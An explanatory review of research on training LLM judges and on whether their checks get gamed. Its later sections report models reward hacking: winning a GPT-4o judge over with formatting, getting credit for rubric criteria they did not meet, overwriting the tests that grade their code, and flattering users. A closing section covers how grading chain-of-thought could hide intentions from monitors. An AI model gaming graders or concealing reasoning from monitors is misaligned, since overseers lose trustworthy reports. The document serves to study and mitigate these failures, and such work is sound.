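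A judge lists its five most important reasons and gives a verdict. Another language model then matches the judge's reasons to the human points, with a score from 0 to 1 for each match. Each reason can match only one point, so a remark like "B follows the instructions better" can't count more than once. Rationale consistency is the total of the match scores divided by the number of human points, averaged over all comparisons.

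In one example, a user wants ads of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, including the idea of playing a game in advance. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, and that B left out the "in advance" idea. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The larger model, o3, made three of the experts' four points and scored 75%. The smaller model, o3-mini, praised B's emoji, layout and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, without checking their length. It scored 0%.

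Over the whole test set, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 40%. This measure counts how many of the human's points a judge found and ignores the judge's other reasons, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were bad. A judge that makes two of the human's points and invents three flaws gets the same score as one that makes those two points and adds three valid ones.

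Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers more narrowly to a model that behaves well during training to protect goals its developers don't share. A judge can prefer emoji without having hidden goals, and nothing in the study suggests that the models had any.

### A reward for human reasons

During training, Wang and colleagues used average precision to score the judge's list of reasons. The scoring program goes down the list, and at each reason that matches a human point, it records the share of reasons so far that match. It then divides the sum of these shares by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points and the judge gives five reasons. If the first, second and fourth match, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4, or about 0.69. If the last three match, it is about 0.36. This encourages the judge to start with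 the reasons that people care about, but invented reasons after the last match don't lower the score.

The reward is this score if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wang and colleagues trained judges with GRPO on this reward, and trained others on the verdict alone. DeepSeek-R1, which had not supplied the reward, then measured rationale consistency:

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
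|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The two trained models earned nearly identical verdict rewards throughout training, but their reasons diverged. On creative writing, which wasn't in the training data, the model rewarded for its reasons ended 1.4 points above its starting level and 8.5 points above the verdict-only model. Rewarding reasons therefore helped there mostly by preventing a loss.

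DeepSeek-R1 also labelled common faults in the individual reasons. Under the verdict-only reward, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, it fell to 0.05%. Wang and colleagues think that the verdict-only model often picked a winner first and then praised it. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one-sided reasons when the model made its choice.

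When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for its reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. This is the reverse of the usual problem, because the verdict was the part that didn't affect the reward.

The combined reward also produced better verdicts than the verdict-only reward. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle differences, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 84.9% to 87.1% for a 30-billion-parameter model. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, it rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger.

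Wang and colleagues then used the two versions of the larger judge to train another model, which they tested on Arena Hard v2, a set of demanding user requests. With the combined reward, its score rose from 19.1% to 21.2% on hard prompts and from 62.0% to 69.1% on creative writing. The confidence intervals overlap for hard prompts but not for creative writing. Creative requests often contain specific conditions, such as a word limit, and the researchers suggest that superficial features are less likely to earn a high score from a judge that checks these conditions.

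### Matching a reference judgment

Few datasets include reasons written by people, so Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reference critiques. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the comments of three experts into one critique. For data that had only a preferred answer, they told Gemini which answer was preferred and had it explain why that answer was better.

A checker then picks out the decisive factors in the reference and decides whether the judge's critique identifies them. The reward is 1 if the judge's verdict is right and the checker accepts the critique, and 0 otherwise. This is less demanding than matching every human point, but it gives no partial credit. Lai and colleagues used Gemini as the checker for the final tests, but used gpt-oss-120b during training because Gemini would have cost too much. In a small test of 53 critiques, Gemini's decisions matched human ones with an F1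 score of 0.90.

Lai and colleagues trained judges of two sizes and then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B. The last column gives Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tests after this training, compared with 53.9 before. The three columns before it give the share of correct verdicts whose critiques failed the check.

| Judge | Verdict accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Failed critiques, HelpSteer3 | Failed critiques, RewardBench2 | Failed critiques, PPE-Preference | Score of the model it trained |
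|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdict and critique | 73.1% | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdict and critique | 76.3% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 61.7 |

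Verdict-only training made the 14B judge's critiques worse on all three test sets but hardly changed the 8B judge's. The combined reward improved both judges' critiques. Models trained with the combined-reward judges also scored 2.1 to 2.3 points higher than those trained with the verdict-only judges, although the gains were uneven. With the 8B judges, the trained model's score rose from 84.3 to 89.2 on WildBench, a set of real user requests, but fell from 30.3 to 26.9 on IFBench, which tests instruction-following.

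Lai and colleagues also calculated how well different measures of a judge predicted the average score of the model it trained. Verdict accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with that score, while the share of comparisons in which both the verdict and the critique passed had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. However, the calculation seems to cover only seven judges. One of them is RRM-32B, whose poor critiques and collapsed training run could account for much of the difference.

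### An audit without reference critiques

Sun and colleagues object to judging a critique by its agreement with a reference, because a good critique may differ from the reference and a bad one may resemble it while making false claims. Their method, decision-certificate supervision, examines the critique itself and gives it three scores.

The soundness score measures whether the claims in a critique are true and follow from one another. A program splits the critique into claims and records which claims depend on which. A language model then checks the claims against the question and the two answers, and each claim is treated as no more reliable than the least reliable claim it depends on.

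For coverage, a language model that hasn't seen the critique reads the question and answers and lists up to six important issues. The score is the weighted share of these issues that the critique addresses with valid claims.

The decision-support score measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion has a fixed weight. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If a critique shows that answer A is better on the first two criteria and doesn't mention the others, A is counted as losing on both of those, which leaves a margin of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 in its favour. Rescaling this margin to run from 0 to 1 gives a score of (1 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.60. If the critique also showed that the answers were equally complete and clear, the score would rise to 0.80.

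The critique's overall quality, Q, is the geometric mean of the three scores. To turn it into training data, Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each comparison, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and ranked them by

(O + 0.5 × Q) / 1.5

where O is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A right verdict scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33, so a good critique can never make up for a wrong verdict. If the eight verdicts were mixed, the best and worst judgments became a training pair. If all eight were right, the pair consisted of the best and worst critiques, provided that their quality differed by more than 0.25. If all were wrong, Sun and colleagues discarded the group.

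This produced about 8,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, including about 3,000 in which both verdicts were right. Sun and colleagues trained first on the best judgments as worked examples and then with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the other. They compared the resulting judges with models trained on the same source data using only the verdicts. On JudgeBench, a judge got credit for a pair of answers only if it was right with the answers in both orders.

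| Model | RM-Bench, verdict only → with critique scores | JudgeBench, verdict only → with critique scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% → 67.0% | 39.1% → 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% → 76.2% | 48.3% → 52.0% |

In an ablation, Sun and colleagues added only the pairs with two correct verdicts to the verdict-only training. The share of RM-Bench comparisons that the Llama model got right in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9%, though part of the gain may come from the extra training data. When they combined the three scores with an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, the share was 43.0%, lower than with no critique scores.

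### How well the audit works

Sun and colleagues tested their scores by editing 2,000 judgments. Replacing the evidence with invented evidence lowered the quality score by more than 0.05 in 89.5% of cases, reversing the verdict did so in 92.0%, and removing key issues did so in 67.4%. Adding a real strength of the losing answer also lowered the score by that much in 16.5% of cases, so the audit sometimes penalises a judge for fairly acknowledging a trade-off.

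The trained judges' critiques also improved on measures not used in training. On the Qwen team's human points, the average precision of the reasons rose from 0.206 to 0.262, or to 0.221 without the pairs in which both verdicts were right. These figures aren't comparable with the consistency percentages above. In another test, Sun and colleagues edited one of the two answers so that an important issue changed. The Llama judge updated its assessment of that issue 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5% before training. Its critiques therefore depended more on the answers it was given, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish that the critiques reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

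The audit doesn't need a reference critique, but its coverage score depends on a list of issues from another model. Sun and colleagues compared these lists with human ones for 500 examples. GPT-4o mini, the model they used, found only 29% of the human issues, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched a human one. The more expensive GPT-4o found 30% of the human issues. A judge can therefore lose reward for leaving out an issue that people didn't consider important, or keep its reward after missing one that they considered important.

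### Valid reasons that differ from the reference

Suppose two answers, A and B, summarise a drug trial. An expert prefers B because A gives the wrong dose. Answer A also leaves out the main side effect, but the expert doesn't mention this. A judge that picks B and cites only the side effect has a valid reason, yet it would earn nothing under either the Qwen team's reward or that of Lai and colleagues. The audit would accept the claim as sound, but the critique would score lower on coverage if the dose was on the list of issues.

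Lai and colleagues accept that this can happen but think it is rare, because strong models mostly agree with the references. Only 3% to 12% of GPT-5-thinking's correct verdicts had critiques that failed the check. This is fairly good evidence that the references usually contain a reason that other capable judges also notice. But a thorough critique can include the reference's reason along with several others, so a low failure rate doesn't show that the other reasons were invalid. A shorter critique that gave only one of those other reasons would still fail. Gemini 3 Pro's own failure rate of 2% to 6% is weaker evidence, because that model also wrote the references and checked the critiques.

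The objection is stronger when a judge has to match every point humans made. On comparisons from HelpSteer3, the best models made only about 40% of the human points, while GPT-5-thinking's critiques passed the decisive-factor check for 88% of its correct verdicts. Strong judges seem to find the main reason much more reliably than they reproduce all the human points.

Some of the reference critiques are questionable too. On PPE-Preference, a test set with only human preferences, Gemini 3 Pro picked the preferred answer 62.7% of the time when it judged for itself. So for more than a third of these comparisons, it wrote a reference critique supporting a verdict it hadn't reached on its own. Its instructions were to support the given label, and to point to minor factors such as tone if the answers had no important differences.

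The standards differ in what they require and in the mistakes they allow:

| Standard | What it requires | Bad critique it could accept | Good critique it could reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| human points (Wang and colleagues) | written human reasons for every training comparison | human points followed by invented ones | one with a valid reason the experts didn't give |
| reference critique (Lai and colleagues) | a strong model, and human comments where available | one that repeats a mistake in the reference | one with a different decisive reason |
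| audit of reported flaws (Shao and colleagues) | expert ratings to train the meta-verifier | one that leaves out real flaws | one with a real flaw that the meta-verifier doesn't recognise |
| audit of the whole argument (Sun and colleagues) | several calls to language models per critique | one that misses an issue absent from the list | one that is brief or acknowledges a trade-off |

The best standard depends on what the judge is for. Any real fatal flaw justifies rejecting a proof, so there is little reason to require the judge to find the same one an expert mentioned. But a judge that predicts which answer people will prefer also has to learn their reasons. If it reaches the human verdict for different reasons, even valid ones, it may get a later comparison wrong when those reasons favor the answer people like less.

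The experiments don't settle which standard trains the best judge. Sun and colleagues tested the 8B judge that Lai and colleagues had trained on reference critiques, and it averaged 60.7% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 64.1% for their own Qwen3-8B judge. But their verdict-only version of Qwen3-8B, which had no supervision of its critiques, scored 60.9%, about the same as Lai and colleagues' judge. Differences in data, prompts and training methods could therefore explain the gap as easily as the choice of standard. A fair test would train the same model on the same comparisons under each standard, and have people who didn't write the reference critiques rate the model's critiques.

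## Whether the checks are gamed in turn

A model trained on a checker's verdicts can earn more reward by writing better text or by writing text that the checker wrongly accepts. The earlier calculation of required checker accuracy assumed that the checker's error rate stays constant during training. Several studies have examined what happens to the text and the error rate once training begins.

### Small checkers and short explanations

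Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from law and medical exams. Under a label-only reward, the share of legal outputs whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7% to 31%. To prevent this, they added a checker, an ordinary copy of the same 7B model. It reads the reasoning and lists the options the reasoning endorses. An output loses reward if this list differs from the final answer, or if the checker can't find a clear judgment on the options. The checker needs no legal knowledge, because it only has to understand phrases like "option A is correct".

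The checker needs to be good at finding inconsistencies. Lin, Jiang and colleagues measured how many inconsistencies models of different sizes could find, using the verdicts of the much larger DeepSeek-V3 as the standard. The 7B model found 94%, a 1.5B model found 40% and a 0.5B model found 21%. A checker that missed 60% of inconsistencies, as the 1.5B model did, would be past the threshold of about 53% in the X-ray calculation. When the team used the 1.5B model as the checker during training, the outputs became simpler and more superficial.

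The 7B checker failed in a different way. When the team used it from the first step, the reasoning became much shorter, and more of it dealt with the options as a group instead of one at a time. A more sensitive check for contradictions wouldn't have stopped this, because a two-line explanation can be consistent with its answer. Lin, Jiang and colleagues point out that a model of this size may lack the knowledge to tell a substantive legal argument from a plausible shortcut.

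They addressed this by training the model in two stages. For the first 15 steps, a pattern-matching program rewarded outputs that discussed the options one by one, whether or not the answer was right. They then replaced that reward with the checker and the label reward. The model went back to discussing options as a group on some questions, but the share of such outputs levelled off.

The full method also recombines options from easy questions into harder new ones. The table gives averages over the two subjects, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge of consistency:

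| Training | Right | Consistent | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| label only | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| new questions only | 61.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
| two stages with checker only | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
| full method | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

The 7.5% improvement in "final accuracy" claimed in the paper's abstract comes from the last column. Ordinary accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, and the two stages with the checker lowered it when the team used them without the new questions. Experts in law and medicine also rated a sample of 50 responses on a five-point scale. Average correctness rose from 3.3 to 3.5 and average readability from 3.1 to 3.2. These are small gains on a small sample, but they suggest that the text didn't get worse in order to pass the checks.

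### Coherence and correctness

Some reward models respond strongly to whether the parts of a solution fit together. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied this in models that score solutions to mathematics problems. They sampled 32 solutions to each question, altered part of the input and measured how far each score moved. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Deleting half of the working, or all of the solution except the final answer, changed them more, as did changing the numbers in the question so that they no longer matched the solution.

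They also had a 1.5B reward model choose the best of several solutions written by a 7B mathematics model. Without any choosing, the 7B model averaged 64.4% on four test sets. With the reward model, the averages were:

| Solutions to choose from | Reward model sees the question | Reward model doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.2% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 66.2% | 66.0% |
| 16 | 66.5% | 66.1% |

With 8 or 16 solutions, the reward model kept most of its usefulness even when it was not shown the problem. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models assess coherence more than whether the reasoning solves the problem.

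That conclusion is a little strong. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a reward model can often infer the question. The models also used the question when they had it, since changing the numbers moved their scores a lot. But they were responding to a mismatch, so this sensitivity wouldn't expose an error that appears in both an X-ray report and its structured field.

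The reward models in these tests were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues didn't train any model on the scores. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that did train a model on a process reward model's scores. Rephrasing the trained model's outputs removed 43% of its gain in reward, so much of the gain had come from the wording.

### Judges that err and rubrics that leave things out

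For open-ended questions, developers often replace the single label with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. One criterion might be "states the maximum daily dose". A language-model judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. The score can be misleading because the judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric may omit something that matters.

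In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks never affected the reward. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from the judge, not the rubric.

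To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the criteria the judge had just started crediting. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. If the judge newly credited 100 equally weighted criteria and all three members rejected 39, the rate of wrong credits would be 39%.

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
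|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Under the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, most of what the model learned late in training was how to get credit for criteria it had not met. An audit before training would have given little warning of this. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria, compared with 5% for gpt-oss-120b. These error rates are not directly comparable with the share of late gains that were false, because the denominators differ, but a developer who knew only the error rates would probably have expected training to go much better.

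The judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. In a third of cases, for example, a criterion asked for two things and the judge gave credit when the answer had only one. Repeating the medical run with 14B and 32B models produced the same rise in wrong credits, so training a larger model didn't solve the problem.

HealthBench, an outside test that scores medical conversations against criteria written by doctors, supports the panel's view. Under the weak judge, the model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, it kept rising and ended at 0.316. Gupta and Joshi describe a separate study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

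Even with the strong judge, the rubric often favored answers that the panel considered worse when judging without it. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare the trained medical model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct, 1.10 points less relevant and 2.91 points less concise.

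The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% depended on claims being correct or on the answer leaving something out. Rubric writers can list facts that an answer should include, but they can't list every false or irrelevant sentence it might contain. As training went on, the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, and they didn't test whether a rubric with more penalties would have prevented the decline.

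Each configuration had only one training run, and the standard of comparison was a set of language models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models used as judges made such similar mistakes that their votes gave only about as much information as two independent ones, so agreement among three judges may provide little more evidence than one judge's verdict.

Models also don't find every weakness, and they can be slow to find the ones they do. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed in which researchers plant a known bias in a rubric judge and watch whether the model learns to exploit it during training. Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments of this type in which models began exploiting six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A 60-step run would therefore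 have revealed none of the eight.

### One run in which formatting won over the judge

A judge can be wrong even when it is given the right answer. In April 2026, the researcher Jinyan Su described a case in *When the Judge Gets Played*, a post on a personal blog. Su's team did 16 training runs, one for each combination of four models and four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B answered factual questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference to decide the reward. Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then the model's judged accuracy rose sharply, both on HotpotQA and on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions that the team used only for testing.

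At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions as correct, up from 5.3% before training. But only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer, slightly fewer than before training. The model had started adding headings, bullet points and invented sections titled "Key context" to its answers. Random variation in the grading doesn't explain the increase, because GPT-4o's total varied by only two points when Su ran it five times on the same answers.

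Su then asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to other models' answers without changing their content. Their judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points, which suggests that the judge favours structured answers in general. However, GPT-4o may have corrected some answers while reformatting them, and Su doesn't report how many contained the reference answer afterwards. Su also says that reformatting barely affected the model that had learned this style, but that model's SimpleQA score rose by 10 points in the main test, about as much as the other models' scores.

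SimpleQA was a held-out set of questions, but the training judge also graded the answers, so the SimpleQA score was falsely reassuring in the same way as the training score. A crude search for the reference answer was more informative because its errors differed from the judge's.

Su's team later replaced the long grading instructions with five lines that ask only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and hasn't seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new instructions work, because the problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs. At that rate, there would be a 27% chance of not seeing it in 20 more runs even if the new instructions made no difference.

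A repaired judge can still be gamed. Gupta and Joshi describe a team that retrained its judge on texts it had wrongly accepted. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search still found texts that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Paying for the text only when the answer is right

Developers can limit the damage from a weak text score by giving it only to outputs with the right label. In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this rule with adding the text score whether or not the label was right. Their models answered questions that require following a chain of eight links through a very long collection of documents. The text score was the share of the known links, such as people and places, that the response named, divided by the highest share in its group of responses.

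The ungated reward was 0.7r + 0.3s, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the text score. In the gated version, a wrong answer earned 0 regardless of its text score. The gate matters here because a model can easily raise the text score by listing names from the documents.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average on five test sets |
|---|---|
| none | 53.3 |
| label only | 53.7 |
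| text score for every response | 57.1 |
| text score for right answers only | 59.0 |

Without the gate, the total reward during training was higher even though both of its parts were lower, because wrong answers also received some reward. A developer who watched only the total would have picked the worse run.

The text score still helped without the gate, and it accounts for more of the improvement over label-only training than the gate does. The gate's 1.9-point advantage comes from a single comparison on one 4B model, and Lin, Zhang and colleagues report the best of the checkpoints they saved. The gated model did about five points better on two of the test sets but slightly worse on another. Overall, the comparison favours the gate, in line with the argument about sums and products. But it tests a narrow idea of text quality, because a response can name every link and still connect them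 wrongly.

### Penalising, screening and changing the prompt

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) defines the main options for handling outputs that a checker flags. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from an output's reward if the checker's score passes a cut-off. By default, this amount equals the reward for a correct answer. A progressive penalty grows with the score. Screening removes flagged outputs from the calculation of the advantages, so that the reward neither encourages nor discourages them.

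In the X-ray task, suppose that 8 of 16 rollouts have the right field and a matching report, 4 have the right field and a contradictory report, and 4 have the wrong field. If the checker flags exactly the 4 contradictory reports, the advantages are:

| Rollout | Number | Label only | Fixed penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right field, matching report | 8 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| right field, contradictory report | 4 | +0.58 | −1.00 | none |
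| wrong field | 4 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.41 |

The penalty pushes the model away from contradictory reports, while screening only stops rewarding them. Screening also shrinks the group, and if all the remaining fields are correct, the reward produces no update.

A penalty can be too small if the checker misses some contradictory reports. If it catches 90% of them, a right field with a contradictory report earns 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, or 0.1 on average. That is more than a wrong field earns, so on a hard image the shortcut still raises the average reward. Doubling the penalty lowers the average to −0.8, but it also doubles the loss for good reports that the checker flags by mistake.

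*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tests training interventions on Qwen3-4B in two settings. In one, the model can overwrite the tests that grade its code, and in the other, it earns part of its reward for flattering users in medical conversations. Another method, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, then drops this instruction afterwards. This is meant to make the model link the behaviour to the instruction.

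In the coding runs without any intervention, about 79% of the final model's answers passed only because they had overwritten the tests. With a perfect detector, penalties reduced this to about zero and screening to 0.9%. With imperfect detectors, cheating emerged in four screening runs and one penalty run, although screening harmed coding ability slightly less. Results from inoculation prompting varied widely between runs. Most settings had only three runs, too few for precise comparisons.

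*Countdown-Code* (2026) also favours penalties. In its tests, penalties and prompting kept cheating below 20%, and prompting worked faster. But only penalties, along with removing examples of cheating from the data used before reinforcement learning, preserved the model's ability to do the task properly. All these methods relied on some knowledge of the true reward or of which outputs were cheating.

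Overwriting a test is easier to define than writing a bad explanation. A program can check whether the original tests pass, but no program can settle whether a radiology report is sound. The results support penalising a contradiction over just discarding the output, provided the detector is good. They are less useful for choosing a penalty when the detector is a language model reading prose.

### Whether to train on the check

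The argument for putting the check in the reward is that a reward based only on the label does nothing to correct the text. Contradictions became much more common under such a reward in the experiments by Jia and colleagues and in the legal runs of Lin, Jiang and colleagues. A check kept out of the reward would only have let the developers stop training early or choose another checkpoint.

The case for holding the check out is that it loses value as evidence once a model has trained on it. Lin, Jiang and colleagues give counts for 2,114 legal questions that make it possible to estimate the loss. Suppose a law firm sends every answer that contradicts its reasoning to a lawyer for review:

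| | Label-only model | Model trained with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 878 | 922 |
| Wrong answers sent for review | 365 (42%) | 82 (9%) |
| Right answers sent for review | 285 | 42 |
| Share of unreviewed answers that are right | 65% | 58% |

Before the consistency reward was introduced, checking for disagreement between the model's reasoning and its answers caught two in five wrong answers. Afterwards it caught fewer than one in ten, although the model made slightly more mistakes. The model had learned to make its reasoning and answers agree whether the answers were right or wrong, and it could do this without deceiving the checker. The firm would have lost most of its warning signal while measured consistency rose from 69% to 94%.

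The trained model's text is still better for some purposes. A lawyer who reads the reasoning to argue with it gains little from an explanation that supports a different option from the one the model selected. The choice depends on whether the developer needs readable explanations or a way to find errors, and a single check is unlikely to provide both.

A common compromise is to train on one check and hold out another. The Stanford team, for example, used its sufficiency measure as the reward and the stricter version only to look for copied questions. Shao and colleagues also included the second model's rating in the reward, so meta-verification doesn't serve as a held-out check.

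The held-out check has to make different mistakes from the check used in the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained on judges that reason before deciding learned to write text that also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality. A second language model from the same family, or with the same instructions, may therefore be a poor held-out check. A keyword search, a human reader or a comparison with the patient's later scans would be less likely to share the weaknesses of the judge used in the reward.

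Mahmoud and colleagues offer a held-out signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without the rubric. While this gap is shrinking, the model is still learning to meet the rubric's criteria. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's score kept rising. A developer can use the signal to decide when to stop training, but because it depends on the rubric, it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

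A trustworthy check that is expensive, such as review by paid radiologists, could be used in the reward only occasionally. Gupta and Joshi report that in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, switching to a perfect checker on every tenth step let models that would have stalled reach normal accuracy, though late. Preventing a complete collapse took a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the words that triggered the faulty checker. Occasional expert review may therefore not be enough to protect a training run whose everyday checker has a serious flaw.

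### Private reasoning and visible text

Some developers accept training on the visible text but not on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers reward a model's outputs directly, so the model learns not to display certain things in them, such as an intention to misbehave. If nobody grades the chain of thought, that information may still appear there, where an automated monitor can find it. Grading the chain of thought could teach the model to leave it out there too.

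Under this policy, developers would reward the X-ray model when its report agrees with the field, because doctors rely on the report. They would not grade the reasoning that precedes the report, and would use that reasoning for audits. But the same weights produce both, so training on the report could still change the reasoning. The policy also rules out much of what the consistency experiments did, because Cao and colleagues and Lin, Jiang and colleagues both rewarded agreement between the answer and the reasoning.

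There is little direct evidence on how much harm such grading does. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes an accident at OpenAI in which automated graders saw the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI looked for signs that this had made the models harder to monitor and concluded that it had not, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. This is reassuring about those runs, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate training on a consistency check, because a reward designed to change the reasoning puts more pressure on it than graders that happen to see it.
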